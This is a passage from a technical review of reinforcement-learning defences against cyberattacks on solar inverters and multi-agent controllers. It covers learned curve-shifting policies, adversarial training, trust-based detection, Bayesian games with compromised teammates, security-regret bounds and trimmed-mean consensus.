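Here c is the share of available active power that an inverter gives up, and the program averages c² over the healthy inverters, as it does the oscillation. The size of the shift is the square root of the sum of the squares of the five breakpoint changes, so moving all five by 0.05 counts as 0.05 × √5 ≈ 0.11 and carries a penalty of about 2 points per decision. The largest shift is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the oscillation measure by about 0.14 or more. The penalty for giving up active power is 0.8 points at 10% and 7.2 points at 30%. Without the third term, training would not favor returning the inverters to their normal settings after an attack.

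None of the four terms penalises a voltage that is steady but too high or too low. The observations don't capture this problem either, because a steady voltage scores zero for oscillation whatever its level. An attack that slowly pushed the voltage out of its permitted range would not trigger this policy.

To keep training simple, Roberts and colleagues trained a single policy that took the average of all the healthy inverters' observations and chose one action for all of them. They then copied the policy to each inverter, where it used only local observations. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Training took about an hour on one server.

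The shortcut makes training differ from operation. If one inverter measures an oscillation of 1.0 and nine others measure 0.1, all ten respond to the average, 0.19, during training. In operation, each copy of the policy responds to its own inverter's measurement, so the copies may choose different shifts, which never happened during training.

### The evidence from the 37-bus feeder

The test network was a standard model of a feeder with 37 buses, or connection points. Each simulation lasted 700 seconds, with a decision every 35 seconds. The time of day, demand and sunshine varied, and the attacker took over between 15% and 50% of the inverter capacity at each bus.

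Roberts and colleagues report two episodes with the trained policy, in both of which the attack began after 200 seconds. Just after 250 seconds, the healthy inverters shifted their curves, and the oscillation stopped almost immediately. In the first episode, at about 9 a.m. with 20% of capacity compromised, the healthy inverters had enough spare reactive capacity to avoid giving up active power. In the second, around noon with 45% compromised, they had to reduce their active power to free capacity for reactive power. When the compromised inverters returned to their original settings at 450 seconds, the healthy ones soon returned to theirs. In a comparison episode with a 45% attack and no defence, the oscillation continued.

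These are single examples, and the paper gives no success rate over many attacks. Peisert and colleagues later showed similar examples on feeders with 37, 123 and 8,500 nodes. They also say that the method needs enough unhacked inverters, but it is unclear how many is enough. The Oahu update reached about four-fifths of Hawaii's rooftop solar systems, so an attacker using the same route could leave far less healthy capacity than in any of these tests.

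The attack was also spread evenly, so every bus kept some healthy inverters. An attack through one manufacturer might take over nearly all the inverters in one neighbourhood and few in the next. Making a decision every 35 seconds is fast enough for an oscillation that damages equipment gradually, but would have been too slow for the Iberian blackout.

### A simple rule as the competitor

Arnold and colleagues' adaptive control method uses healthy inverters to counteract hacked ones without training. Each healthy inverter follows a fixed rule. It compares the voltage it measures with a smoothed version of that voltage, and while the two differ by more than a set amount, it keeps shifting its curve, faster when the difference is larger. The rule requires no map of the network and no communication.

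They proved that it stops the oscillation if the healthy devices can reach a stable state and are suitably placed on the network. Having a healthy device at every node guarantees the second condition. There is no such proof for the learned policy.

Peisert and colleagues argue that learning is still worthwhile because an early version of the rule, which always shifted curves in one direction, could leave the voltage too low. In their example on a 34-bus feeder, this version stopped the oscillation, but the voltage dropped. The 2022 version avoids this by raising the voltage where it is below a threshold and lowering it where it is above.

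A better argument for learning is that a learned policy can use other equipment on the feeder. In one of Peisert and colleagues' simulations, the attack made the voltages of the three phases unequal. (Grids carry power on three wires, called phases, whose voltages should be nearly the same.) The learned policy lowered the voltages enough to make the feeder's voltage regulator respond, which reduced the imbalance further. A rule that responds only to oscillation would not have used the regulator this way.

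### Unequal phases and faster training

Arnold, Ngo and colleagues (2022) trained policies for both kinds of attack in *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies for Distributed Energy Resource Cyber Attack Mitigation*. They measure imbalance as the largest difference between one phase and the average of the three, divided by that average. If the phases are at 1.03, 1.00 and 0.97, the imbalance is 3%. Motors run hotter on an unbalanced supply, and protective relays may disconnect equipment.

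Their policy can shift the curves on each phase separately, by up to 0.1. They also changed the training to use the worst oscillation and imbalance anywhere on the feeder instead of the average, which makes one badly affected bus harder to miss.

Their learning method is simpler than PPO. The program nudges all the policy's parameters in a random direction and runs an episode, then nudges them the opposite way and runs another. If the first return is −40 and the second −60, it moves the parameters in the first direction. It repeats this for several directions and averages the most promising ones. Adam, a standard optimisation method, adjusts the step size for each parameter.

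On the 37-node feeder, with 10% to 40% of capacity compromised, random search took about 80 rounds of training to learn to counter an imbalance attack. PPO took more than three times as many, though the paper describes the gain as an order of magnitude. The difference may be even smaller when measured in episodes. The paper's settings list 16 episodes for random search and 8 for PPO. If those are episodes per round, random search took about 1,280 episodes in total and PPO at least 1,920.

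Training time matters because a policy for one feeder may not suit another. PPO often took tens of hours to train on the 8,500-node feeder, and small rural utilities may not have the computers or staff for that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested future research on a single policy that works on any network layout.

In an example with 30% of inverters compromised, the learned policy reduced the largest imbalance from 3% to less than 1%. This required a neural network, but a linear policy, in which each action is a weighted sum of the observations, was enough to counter oscillation. The success of both the linear policy and the fixed rule suggests that oscillation is fairly easy to counter once the healthy inverters can shift their curves.

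### An attacker who knows the policy

The attackers in the Berkeley tests follow a script and do not adapt to the defence. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, consider an attacker who uses a complete copy of the policy to plan the attack. In their setting, one central controller operates all the voltage equipment on a 123-bus feeder, including 20 solar inverters, and makes a decision every hour. The attacker falsifies the voltage readings that reach the controller, by up to 0.1 each, rather than taking over equipment. A true voltage of 1.00 can then appear as anything from 0.90 to 1.10, a range twice as wide as the permitted one of 0.95 to 1.05.

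The attacker looks for false readings that lead the controller towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Because the policy is a neural network, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each reading to do the most harm. The simpler attack takes one large step in that direction, while the stronger one takes 20 small steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

In adversarial training, the controller learns under such attacks. Chung and Zhang trained it normally for 1,000 episodes to teach it the basic task, then for another 8,000 with attacks in about half of the updates. In those updates, the program calculates the value of the next state from the false readings. The κ rule of Klima and colleagues also makes the next state look worse during learning, but here the attacker corrupts what the controller observes instead of what it does.

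They tested each policy for 50 simulated days and counted the times a bus was outside the permitted range:

| Training | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With the one-step attack | 0 | 257 |
| With the 20-step attack | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack also protected against the weaker one, but training against the weaker attack gave only partial protection against the stronger one. Without an attack, the policy trained against the stronger attack performed no worse than the ordinary policy, with an average return of −6.73 compared with −7.11.

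The ordinary policy had 650 violations even when nobody attacked it, so it may be a weak baseline that simply needed more varied training. The tests also used only three daily demand patterns and held the attacker to the same limit of 0.1 as the training, so they don't show what happens when an attacker exceeds it.

The two attacks also show why return is a poor substitute for a hard limit. The one-step attack reduced the ordinary policy's return more, to −23.34 compared with −19.96 under the 20-step attack, but the 20-step attack caused nearly twice as many violations. A designer who ranked the attacks by lost return would therefore have trained against the one that caused fewer violations.

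### Deciding which neighbours to trust

Chung and Zhang's controller tolerates false readings without identifying them. Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava (2026) try to identify them with *DynaTrust-VVC*, a method for inverters that exchange information with their neighbours. A passing cloud changes voltages at several nearby inverters, so an unusual reading is probably genuine if the neighbours' readings show a similar change. This reasoning fails if the attacker falsifies the readings of several neighbours in the same way, because the false readings then match.

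Their solution is to check each neighbour's message against the physics of the grid. An inverter knows roughly how the voltage at each neighbour responds to changes in active and reactive power. It predicts the change in voltage from the changes in power that its neighbours report, and compares this with the change in voltage they report. If the two differ by d, its trust in that message is

exp(−(d/0.02)² / 2)

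which is 1 for a perfect match. In the main test, three inverters suddenly reported voltages 0.035 too low, although their power had not changed. That gives a trust of about 0.22. Trust falls at once but recovers slowly, closing 0.2% of the gap to 1 each minute, so it takes almost six hours to make up half of what it lost.

The test simulated ten inverters on a 123-bus feeder in 27 runs, with nine random variations of each of three days. The method detected the coordinated attack within a minute in every run, while the same system with fixed trust in its neighbours never detected it. An index that combines detecting the attack, locating it, limiting the damage and keeping voltages in range rose from 0.227 to 0.315 across four kinds of attack.

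Most of that gain came from detection. Compared with no defence, the method reduced the deviation from normal operation by only 3% in the coordinated attack and by 26% when a single inverter had a false reading. There was little harm to prevent in these tests, since 99.6% of buses stayed within the permitted range without any defence.

The method missed two other attacks, one in which the false reading drifted gradually and one in which the attacker replayed old data. The formula helps to explain why it missed the drift, since a change of 0.035 over four hours moves the reading by only about 0.00015 a minute, which leaves trust at almost exactly 1. In the replay attack, the deviation was 24% larger with the defence than without it.

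A more basic weakness is that Rafy and colleagues assume the attacker falsifies voltages but the reported changes in power are true. An attacker who controls the whole inverter could invent a change in power that matches the false voltage, and the message might then pass the check. The method therefore works against corrupted sensors, but probably not against a neighbour with a Byzantine failure.

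### Secret signals in a virtual power plant

A virtual power plant is a company or program that runs many small generators and batteries as if they were one plant. It usually has no map of the grid it is connected to, so it can't make the predictions that Rafy and colleagues' inverters rely on. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for these plants in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*.

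The plant makes small, secret changes to the power of some devices and checks whether the expected trace appears in the voltages that other devices report. It uses earlier measurements to learn how large the trace should be. If an attacker has replaced the readings or overwritten the commands, the trace will be missing or distorted. Larger changes are easier to detect, but they disturb the grid more.

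A learned policy chooses how large to make them. It receives a recommendation from a game in which the plant first commits to a defence and the attacker then picks the best response, and it loses reward for departing from that recommendation. Because the attacker's type is unknown, the plant keeps probabilities for the type of attack, its strength and its stealth, and updates them after each episode.

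The tests had three kinds of attack: false readings, altered commands and blocked messages. The score was the macro-F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications for each kind of attack and averages over the three, with 1 as a perfect score. In the hardest test, the attacker's behaviour changed over time and the grid had been rewired since training. The table includes two learning methods, PPO and TD3, an actor-critic method that uses two critics to avoid overestimating values:

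| Method | 13-bus feeder | 123-bus feeder |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the game | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.620 | 0.520 |
| PPO with the game | 0.591 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.670 | 0.632 |
| Random secret signals | 0.660 | 0.517 |

The game improved TD3 but made PPO worse, so the paper's conclusion that the combined method consistently beats learning alone is too strong. The differences are also uncertain because each score is an average of ten runs that varied by about 0.1 to 0.25. On the smaller feeder, random signals did nearly as well as the best method, which suggests much of the benefit comes from the secret signals themselves.

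The defence identifies attacks but does not restore the voltage. Algikar and colleagues describe how to extend it to coordinated attacks on several devices, but they did not test the extension.

### Responding to symptoms or finding the attacker

The main advantage of the Berkeley policies is that they respond to what happens on the grid, whatever caused it. They would also help if a technician had entered the wrong settings or if two small grids had inverters that did not work well together. They also avoid false alarms. When a harmless drop in solar output changed the voltage, Rafy and colleagues' method raised false alarms 10.7% of the time, or more than six minutes in every hour for each inverter.

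False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If a detector gives one false alarm a month and a real attack happens once in ten years, there are about 120 false alarms for each real one. Disconnecting an inverter after every alarm would do more harm than most attacks. Shifting an inverter's curve for a few minutes does little harm, so it is reasonable to do it before anyone knows what caused the alarm.

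Because this defense does not remove the attacker, the healthy inverters have to keep compensating for as long as the attack lasts, which reduces their solar output around noon. An attacker who knew the policy could cause oscillation just to force this reduction. Chung and Zhang's results show how much damage such knowledge can do to an unprepared policy, but the Berkeley experiments did not test the curve-shifting policies against such an attacker.

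Healthy inverters also respond only to symptoms that the designer thought to measure. Roberts and colleagues' policy covers oscillation, and covering imbalance required a new reward and new training.

The two approaches suit different time scales. Healthy inverters could respond to symptoms within a minute, while a detector collects evidence about which devices to inspect or reset. A false alarm would then lead to a technician's visit instead of a power cut. Each study tests only one of the two approaches, so neither shows whether they work together. When healthy inverters shift their curves, they change the voltages that a detector relies on, which might trigger a false alarm.

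## Cooperating when an unidentified teammate may be compromised

The healthy inverters in the Berkeley tests did not need to know which devices an attacker controlled, because shifting their curves helped whichever ones those were. In other tasks, the right action depends on who is compromised. A robot carrying one end of a heavy beam should put it down if an attacker controls its partner. Otherwise it should lift when its partner lifts, because a robot that never trusts its partner will not move any beams.

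In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let each controller estimate which teammate is compromised and act on that estimate. Sun and Wang study what a team can learn without such an estimate while an attacker secretly replaces some of its actions. They prove that experience alone can fail to answer the most important question.

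### Hidden types

A Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, is a standard model for players who lack information about one another. Chance assigns each player a type before play begins, and the other players do not see it. Li and colleagues add types to the Dec-POMDP, the model of a team whose members each observe only part of the system. Controller i has type θᵢ = 0 if it is healthy and 1 if it is compromised. Types stay fixed throughout the episode. At each step, the healthy controllers follow their policies and the attacker simultaneously chooses the compromised controller's action.

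The method needs a prior probability for each possible assignment of types before the episode starts. Li and colleagues assume that at most one controller is compromised. They give a fully healthy team a probability of 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 equally among the controllers. In a team of two, each controller is compromised with probability 0.25. A healthy controller can rule itself out, so the initial probability that its partner is compromised is 0.25/0.75, or one in three.

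It then revises this belief using Bayes' rule. If p is the current probability that the partner is compromised, the new probability after seeing the partner act is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)h)

where c is the probability that a compromised partner would have acted this way, and h is the probability that a healthy one would have. Suppose a healthy partner makes the expected move 90% of the time and a compromised one 30% of the time. After one unexpected move, the belief rises from 0.33 to 0.78, and after a second to 0.96. If the first move is the expected one, the belief falls to 0.14.

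An attacker who acts exactly like a healthy controller leaves the belief unchanged, because c and h are then equal. The attacker does no harm while behaving this way, but can wait until a single bad action would do the most damage.

Bayes' rule also cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Since the prior excludes two compromised controllers, exact updating could never conclude that an attack through a shared password had compromised both, however strong the evidence. Li and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the method to several compromised controllers. The prior would then have to make joint failures more likely than they would be if controllers failed independently, or it would have the same flaw as a simulator that switches off each controller separately.

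In operation, a controller cannot calculate c and h because it has no access to its teammates' policies or the attacker's. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief from what the controller has observed so far. In simulation, the program has a record of who is compromised, so it can correct the network's estimates. Because the network learns to recognise the kinds of attacker used in training, its estimates may be wrong for an attacker who behaves differently.

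### Acting on the evidence

A policy for this game can aim for the best average under the prior:

maximise Σ p(θ) min V(θ)

Here V(θ) is the expected return when the types are θ, the minimum is over everything the attacker could do, and the sum is over all assignments of types. Li and colleagues call the solution an *ex ante* ("beforehand") equilibrium. They prefer an *ex interim* equilibrium, which replaces the prior p(θ) with the current belief, p(θ | history). In this equilibrium, each healthy controller updates its belief by Bayes' rule and follows the best policy given that belief, while the attacker does as much harm as possible.

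In the simplest test game, two controllers each choose one of two actions, 100 times in a row. In one state they succeed if their actions match, and in the other if they differ. Suppose each success earns 1 point. Two healthy controllers can agree on what to do in each state and earn 100 points. If one is compromised and knows the agreement, it can make every round fail. The healthy one can prevent this by choosing at random, which earns 50 points on average whatever the attacker does.

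The controller initially believes there is a one in three chance that its partner is compromised, so keeping to the agreement earns an expected 2/3 of a point per round, compared with 1/2 for choosing randomly. A controller that never updates this belief always keeps to the agreement. One that updates switches to random choices after the first failure, because a healthy partner never causes one. Both earn 100 points with a healthy partner, but with a compromised partner the controller that updates earns 49.5 and the other earns 0.

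In most game theory, a plan made beforehand can include a switch of this kind, such as "if my partner lets me down, choose at random". Li and colleagues' *ex ante* solution leaves this out because it weighs the types by the prior whatever has happened so far, so their comparison is between controllers that use the evidence and ones that ignore it.

They prove that both equilibria exist if policies can include random choices, but may not otherwise. They also prove that the updating policy does at least as well as the other against the worst attacker as time goes to infinity, because the belief approaches the truth. This proof requires every possible type to have a prior above zero. It doesn't limit the damage done before the belief becomes accurate, which matters for a grid that can collapse in seconds.

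### Training the team and its attacker together

The training program is an actor-critic method built on MAPPO, the version of PPO for several controllers. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws the types from the prior, so about half the episodes have no attacker.
2. During the episode, the belief network estimates who is compromised, and each healthy controller's policy uses this estimate along with its observations. A separate attacker network chooses the compromised controller's actions.
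3. The critic learns the Q-values of the actions that were actually carried out.
4. The team's policy changes in the direction that raises the return, using only data from healthy controllers. The attacker network changes in the direction that lowers it.
5. The belief network learns to predict the types more accurately.

The attacker has to learn faster than the team, or the team will practise against a weak opponent and look safer than it is. Li and colleagues therefore updated the attacker in every round and the team only every fifth round, or every tenth in the matching game. In theory, the attacker could take larger learning steps instead, but they found that this made training unstable.

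They prove that a method of this kind converges to the desired equilibrium with probability 1, but only under assumptions that include a stable equilibrium existing for the training to reach. They do not guarantee how long convergence takes.

### Results in three games

Besides the matching game, Li and colleagues used two standard tests for learned teams. In Level-Based Foraging, four players on a 12-by-12 grid must cooperate to collect food. In the other test, a scenario from the video game StarCraft II, four marines fight three marines run by the game. When an attacker controls one of the four, the other three have to defeat an equal number of opponents while their teammate works against them.

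They compared their method, EIR-MAPPO, with five others:

- MADDPG and MAPPO, which train teams without attackers
- M3DDPG, which prepares each controller for small harmful changes in its teammates' actions
- RMAAC, which prepares them for false observations
- EAR-MAPPO, which trains with hidden attackers but has no belief network

They also trained an ideal team that was told who was compromised.

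After training, they froze each team and trained a new attacker against it for each position in the team, using five random seeds. Against these attackers, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return possible under attack in all three games (50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft) and did about as well as the ideal team. Without an attacker, it performed as well as ordinary MAPPO.

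In the StarCraft battles, a compromised marine could harm its team without firing at anyone. On a MADDPG team, it walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one alone against three enemies. On an EAR-MAPPO team, it advanced as if to help. Two damaged marines retreated, apparently relying on it for cover, and the enemy killed a third marine. The EIR-MAPPO team concentrated its fire and moved weak marines out of range while a healthy one shielded them.

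Li and colleagues also tested teammates that acted at random, added noise to one controller's observations, and reused attackers trained against other methods. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81% more reward than the baselines in the matching game, 5.88% more in foraging and 25.45% more in StarCraft. It coped well with noisy observations despite never having trained with them, because false observations do harm only by changing a controller's actions, and the team had learned to cope with bad actions. That may not hold in general, since the larger 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues found teams that coped with disturbed actions but failed when their observations were wrong.

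It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the beliefs. EAR-MAPPO was meant to isolate their effect by removing only the belief network from the full method, but this also removed the team's memory, because in the published settings the belief network has memory and the network that chooses actions does not. A fairer comparison would have given EAR-MAPPO a memory of the same size without training it to identify the compromised teammate.

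The games also limited the attacker to misleading its teammates or refusing to help. StarCraft's rules in this test prevent a marine from shooting its teammates, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging game so that a compromised player couldn't block the others. A compromised inverter can do more harm because it can disturb the voltage directly.

These results, from games with two to four controllers, were strong for 2023, but newer methods have since improved on them. Kazari and Dán allow for attackers with any goal, which means infinitely many types of attacker. They group attackers by how well a reference team performs against them, so training again involves a finite number of types. Their method, BATPAL, outperformed the leading earlier methods under a wide variety of attacks.

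### Where the prior comes from

A prior of 0.5 gives the team plenty of practice against attackers, but real attacks are much rarer, which affects how the belief network's estimates should be interpreted.

Suppose the network is accurate in training and estimates a 90% chance that a teammate is compromised. Training started from even odds, so the evidence has multiplied the odds of an attack by nine. If in reality only one episode in 1,000 has an attacker, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. A team trained on the 0.5 prior would still treat its teammate as an enemy, and would nearly always be wrong.

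That may still be the right choice if missed attacks do great harm, so it seems better to treat the prior as a way to set the level of caution, like κ in Klima and colleagues' learning rule, than as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

The effect of the prior fades as evidence accumulates. In the earlier example, each unexpected move multiplies the odds by seven, so it takes four such moves to raise the belief from one in 1,000 to above one half, but only one if the belief starts at one in three. The three extra moves take three seconds for a controller that acts every second and three hours for one that acts every hour, like the voltage controller in Chung and Zhang's tests.

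### An attacker who sees the plan

Sun and Wang use no prior. In their model, a central planner sees the full state and chooses a joint action, called the plan, for the team. The attacker sees the plan and may replace the compromised controllers' part of it before anyone acts. If the plan is (open, close, open) and the third controller is compromised, the team might carry out (open, close, close), and the planner would see only the result.

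The worst-case value W(π), the lowest expected return that the attacker can force on a policy π, allows for replacements that are random or depend on everything that has happened so far. Sun and Wang show that the best worst-case value can nevertheless be calculated one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode:

V(s) = max min E[R + V(s′)]

The maximum is over the team's plans a, the minimum is over the attacker's replacements u, and E is the average over the reward R and the next state s′ that follow. The attacker chooses after the team, so it can pick a different replacement for each plan. Randomising does not help the team, because the attacker sees which plan was drawn before it acts.

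An attacker who must choose without seeing the plan is weaker, because one replacement has to serve against every plan the team might have drawn. The formula becomes

V(s) = max min Σ p(a) E[R + V(s′)]

where the maximum now runs over the probabilities p(a) with which the team picks its plans. Here randomising can be essential.

Sun and Wang give a one-step example in which a healthy controller and a compromised one each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 point if the choices differ. An attacker who sees the healthy controller's choice copies it, and the team earns nothing. If the attacker can't see the choice, the team earns 1/2 point on average when the healthy controller picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, but still earns nothing in the worst case when it always picks the same number.

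The attacker's information can also change which action is best. Suppose the healthy controller has a third option that always earns 0.4. If the attacker sees the plan, this option is best, because the other two can earn 0. If the attacker doesn't see it, choosing 0 or 1 at random is better, because it earns 0.5 on average.

This gives designers a reason to keep plans secret. Broadcasting the whole plan to every device gives the stronger position to an attacker who controls one of them. If each device receives only its own instruction, the attacker knows less, but may still be able to guess the rest from past behaviour unless the planner randomises. Li and colleagues' attacker acts at the same time as the team, so their equilibrium may require random choices.

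### The part of regret that learning can reduce

In learning theory, regret measures how much a learner loses by not using the best policy from the start. Sun and Wang use security regret, which compares policies by their worst-case value. Let v* be the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach, and W(πₖ) the worst-case value of πₖ, the policy the team uses in episode k. The security regret for that episode is v* − W(πₖ). Even in an episode without an attack, it is zero only if the team's policy is as safe as possible.

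Let mₖ be the expected return against what the attacker really does in episode k. The security regret then splits into two parts:

v* − W(πₖ) = (v* − mₖ) + (mₖ − W(πₖ))

The first part, the return regret, compares the best possible worst-case value with the return the team gets. Because the team sees its rewards, it can learn to reduce this regret. The second part, the response gap, is how much lower the return could have been under the most harmful attack. This gap is never negative, and the team cannot observe it.

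Suppose the best possible worst-case value is 8. The team's policy has an expected return of 7 against the actual attack, but the worst attack would reduce that to 3. The security regret is 5, made up of 1 point of return regret and a response gap of 4. If the attacker now stops interfering and the return rises to 9, the return regret falls to −1 and the gap grows to 6. The team seems to be doing better, but its security regret is still 5 because the worst attack would still reduce its return to 3.

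### Two worlds that look the same

The team cannot learn the size of the gap from experience. For example, suppose plan A has always yielded a reward of 1 and plan B always yields 0.5. In the safe world, nobody can change these rewards. In the vulnerable world, a compromised controller could reduce A's reward to 0 at any time, but it never does.

| | Safe world | Vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|
| Observed payoff of A | 1 | 1 |
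| Observed payoff of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case value of A | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-case value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safest plan | A | B |

The observed payoffs are identical in both worlds, so any learning method behaves identically in both, and more episodes would not help the team find out which world it is in. Suppose the team chooses A in a fraction q of the episodes. In the safe world, each choice of B gives a security regret of 0.5, for an average of 0.5(1 − q) per episode. In the vulnerable world, each choice of A gives the same regret, for an average of 0.5q. The two averages add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Over 1,000 episodes, the team therefore has a security regret of at least 250 in one of the worlds.

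Sun and Wang prove the general result with a construction in which safety has no price. There are two controllers, each choosing 0 or 1, and the second one is compromised. The team even knows this. The rewards for each combination of actions are:

| | Attacker plays 0 | Attacker plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World 0, first controller plays 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World 0, first controller plays 1 | 1 | 0 |
| World 1, first controller plays 0 | 1 | 0 |
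| World 1, first controller plays 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker always plays 0, so every episode earns 1 whatever the team does. The first controller is safe playing 0 in world 0 and playing 1 in world 1. So each world has a plan that earns 1 against any attack, but the team can't tell from its experience which plan that is.

For any learning method, the security regrets in the two worlds add up to exactly 1 per episode, or K over K episodes, so the expected security regret is K/2 or more in at least one world. The return regret is zero in both worlds, so all of the security regret comes from the response gap.

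The result is troubling for methods that focus on identifying the compromised controller. Here its identity is known from the start, but that is not enough to work out how to protect the team, because what the controller could do is unknown. The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms left similar uncertainty about what the attackers could have done, because they did not use all the access they had.

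Bayes' rule does not solve this problem, because both worlds predict the same observations and so the evidence leaves the probability of each unchanged. A prior can still help the team decide, but it has to come from outside the data. In the example of plans A and B, a designer who wants the highest expected worst-case value should choose A only if the probability of the vulnerable world is below one half.

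The team can learn more if it assumes something about the attacker's behaviour. If an attacker who can ruin plan A does so in one episode in ten, a team facing such an attacker has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 runs of plan A without an attack, so a long quiet period is good evidence of safety. It provides no such evidence if the attacker may be waiting for the right moment.

A more reliable remedy is for engineers to take over a controller themselves, in a simulator or on a test bench, and try its most harmful actions. Sun and Wang's result applies to a team that lacks this evidence and sees only its plans, rewards and states while the attacker decides what happens. In the second construction, testing each of the first controller's actions once while the second plays 1 would settle the question.

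### A bound on security regret

Sun and Wang also describe a learner whose return regret grows slowly. It does not try to identify the compromised controllers or work out which actions they replaced. In each episode, it goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the rewards and next states that each possible policy would lead to.
2. It keeps a set of candidate models that agree closely enough with its past predictions. For every step and state, a candidate specifies a recommended action and a minimum return that can be expected from there.
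3. It chooses a random mix of policies. The mix should leave as little room as possible for a candidate that agrees with the current predictions but implies a much higher return.
4. It draws one policy from the mix, runs it, and uses the result to improve the predictions.

In the third step, the learner either uses policies that are nearly as good as any remaining candidate implies, or tries policies that will show which candidates are wrong.

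For K episodes, with K at least 2, Sun and Wang prove that

expected security regret ≤ 114 H² S √(AKL) + expected total response gap

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1.
- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of joint actions the planner can choose from.
- K is the number of episodes.
- L is log(128 H² A (K + 1)² K⁴), which grows slowly.

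The first term also bounds the expected return regret, whatever the attacker does. It grows roughly with the square root of K, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves its average per episode. The second term is the sum of the response gaps. The two-world construction shows that no learner can avoid these gaps in general.

If the attacker always does the greatest possible harm, the response gap is zero and the team's average security regret shrinks towards zero. If each attack comes within 0.01 points of the worst possible, the gap adds at most 0.01 per episode. The team therefore learns to be safe when attacks are consistently close to the worst possible, but may remain vulnerable if they are mild.

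The bound is too loose to be very informative for systems of realistic size. On the ten-by-ten puddle board, with four joint actions, ten-step episodes and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total reward per episode is at most 10, so regret cannot exceed 10 per episode. The bound falls below this limit only after about ten trillion episodes. A real learner would probably do much better than its proven bound, but Sun and Wang's results are theorems and do not show how much better.

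The bound gets worse as the system grows. Thirty devices that can each be on or off have 2³⁰ joint actions, which multiplies the first term by √(2³⁰), or 32,768, compared with a single action. If the state records whether each of the 30 devices works, S is also 2³⁰, and the bound grows in direct proportion to S. This is still an improvement over directly adapting an existing method by Appel and Kosoy, which would give a bound that grows with S¹·⁵ and is ten times larger for 100 states.

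The proof also assumes that the learner can solve the third step by finding a mix of policies within 1/K² of the best one, measured against every remaining candidate. Sun and Wang do not show that a computer can do this in a reasonable time, so the bound mainly shows how much information the team needs. A practical version would need to approximate this step, and the error would add to the regret.

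Central planning may be the hardest requirement to meet in distributed control. Li and colleagues' controllers can act on their own observations after training, but Sun and Wang's planner needs the full state and must send every controller its part of the plan at each step. During the Polish attack, the grid operators lost this kind of connection to the farms. The planner must also be secure, since an attacker who took it over could choose every controller's actions.

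## Learning from neighbours when some of them send false data

Controllers that learn from one another do not need a central planner or trainer. But a false message during training can do lasting damage, because it shapes the policy that the controllers keep using after the attack ends.

In the usual setting, each controller exchanges data with its neighbours on a communication network. All the controllers see the state and the joint action, but each sees only its own reward. They all try to maximise the team's average reward, so each has to learn from its neighbours how good an action is for the rest of the team.

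### Averaging by consensus

In QD-learning, a method from 2013, each controller keeps its own table of Q-values. After every step, controller i corrects its entry for the current state and joint action:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + β Σ (Qⱼ − Qᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ ]

The last term is ordinary Q-learning with the controller's own reward rᵢ. The sum over neighbours j pulls the controller's estimate towards theirs, and β (beta) sets the strength of the pull. Researchers call this consensus averaging. Because α shrinks faster than β, the controllers end up agreeing. Without an attack, they agree on the correct Q-values for the team's average reward.

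Suppose three neighbouring controllers have estimates of 10, 12 and 17 for the same action, and β is 0.2. If we ignore new rewards, one round of averaging changes the estimates to 11.8, 12.6 and 14.6. Their average is still 13, because the adjustment between any two controllers changes their estimates by equal and opposite amounts. With more rounds, all three estimates approach 13.

Now suppose that the third controller is compromised and keeps sending 17 regardless of what it receives. The other two still move towards 17, and after 20 rounds both are within 0.1 of it. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) proves that a single compromised controller can drive all the others in a connected network of any size to any value. The healthy controllers' own rewards cannot counteract this, because α shrinks towards zero.

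*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proved that actor-critic learning has the same weakness. One controller that kept learning from its own rewards but ignored its neighbours made all the others learn policies that served its goal instead of the team's.

### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

The most common defence is the trimmed mean. A controller that expects at most f false reports sorts the values it has, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. For example, the plain mean of 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1,000 is 208.8. With f = 1, the controller drops 10 and 1,000, and the mean of the other three is 11.3.

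This result is slightly higher than 11, the average of the four honest values, because the controller also dropped an honest 10. An attacker who sent 12 instead of 1,000 would have caused the same error, and no false value could move the result below 10.7 or above 11.3. Trimming therefore removes the advantage of sending extreme values, but small false values can still shift the result. It also cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest controller with an unusual reward.

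### How many neighbours are enough

With f false senders, a controller needs at least 2f + 1 values for any to remain after trimming. Reaching agreement takes more, because a compromised controller can send different values to different neighbours. Even if every controller has a link to every other, the standard requirement is at least 3f + 1 controllers, or 31 to tolerate ten false senders. The same requirement applies to Lamport and colleagues' generals with unsigned messages.

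In a sparser network, the arrangement of the links matters too. For example, a network might have two groups of five controllers, with each controller linked to all the others in its own group and to one in the other group. The first group's estimates are all 5 and the second group's are all 9. If every controller drops one value at each end, it discards the only value it receives from the other group. The two groups never agree, even though no controller is compromised.

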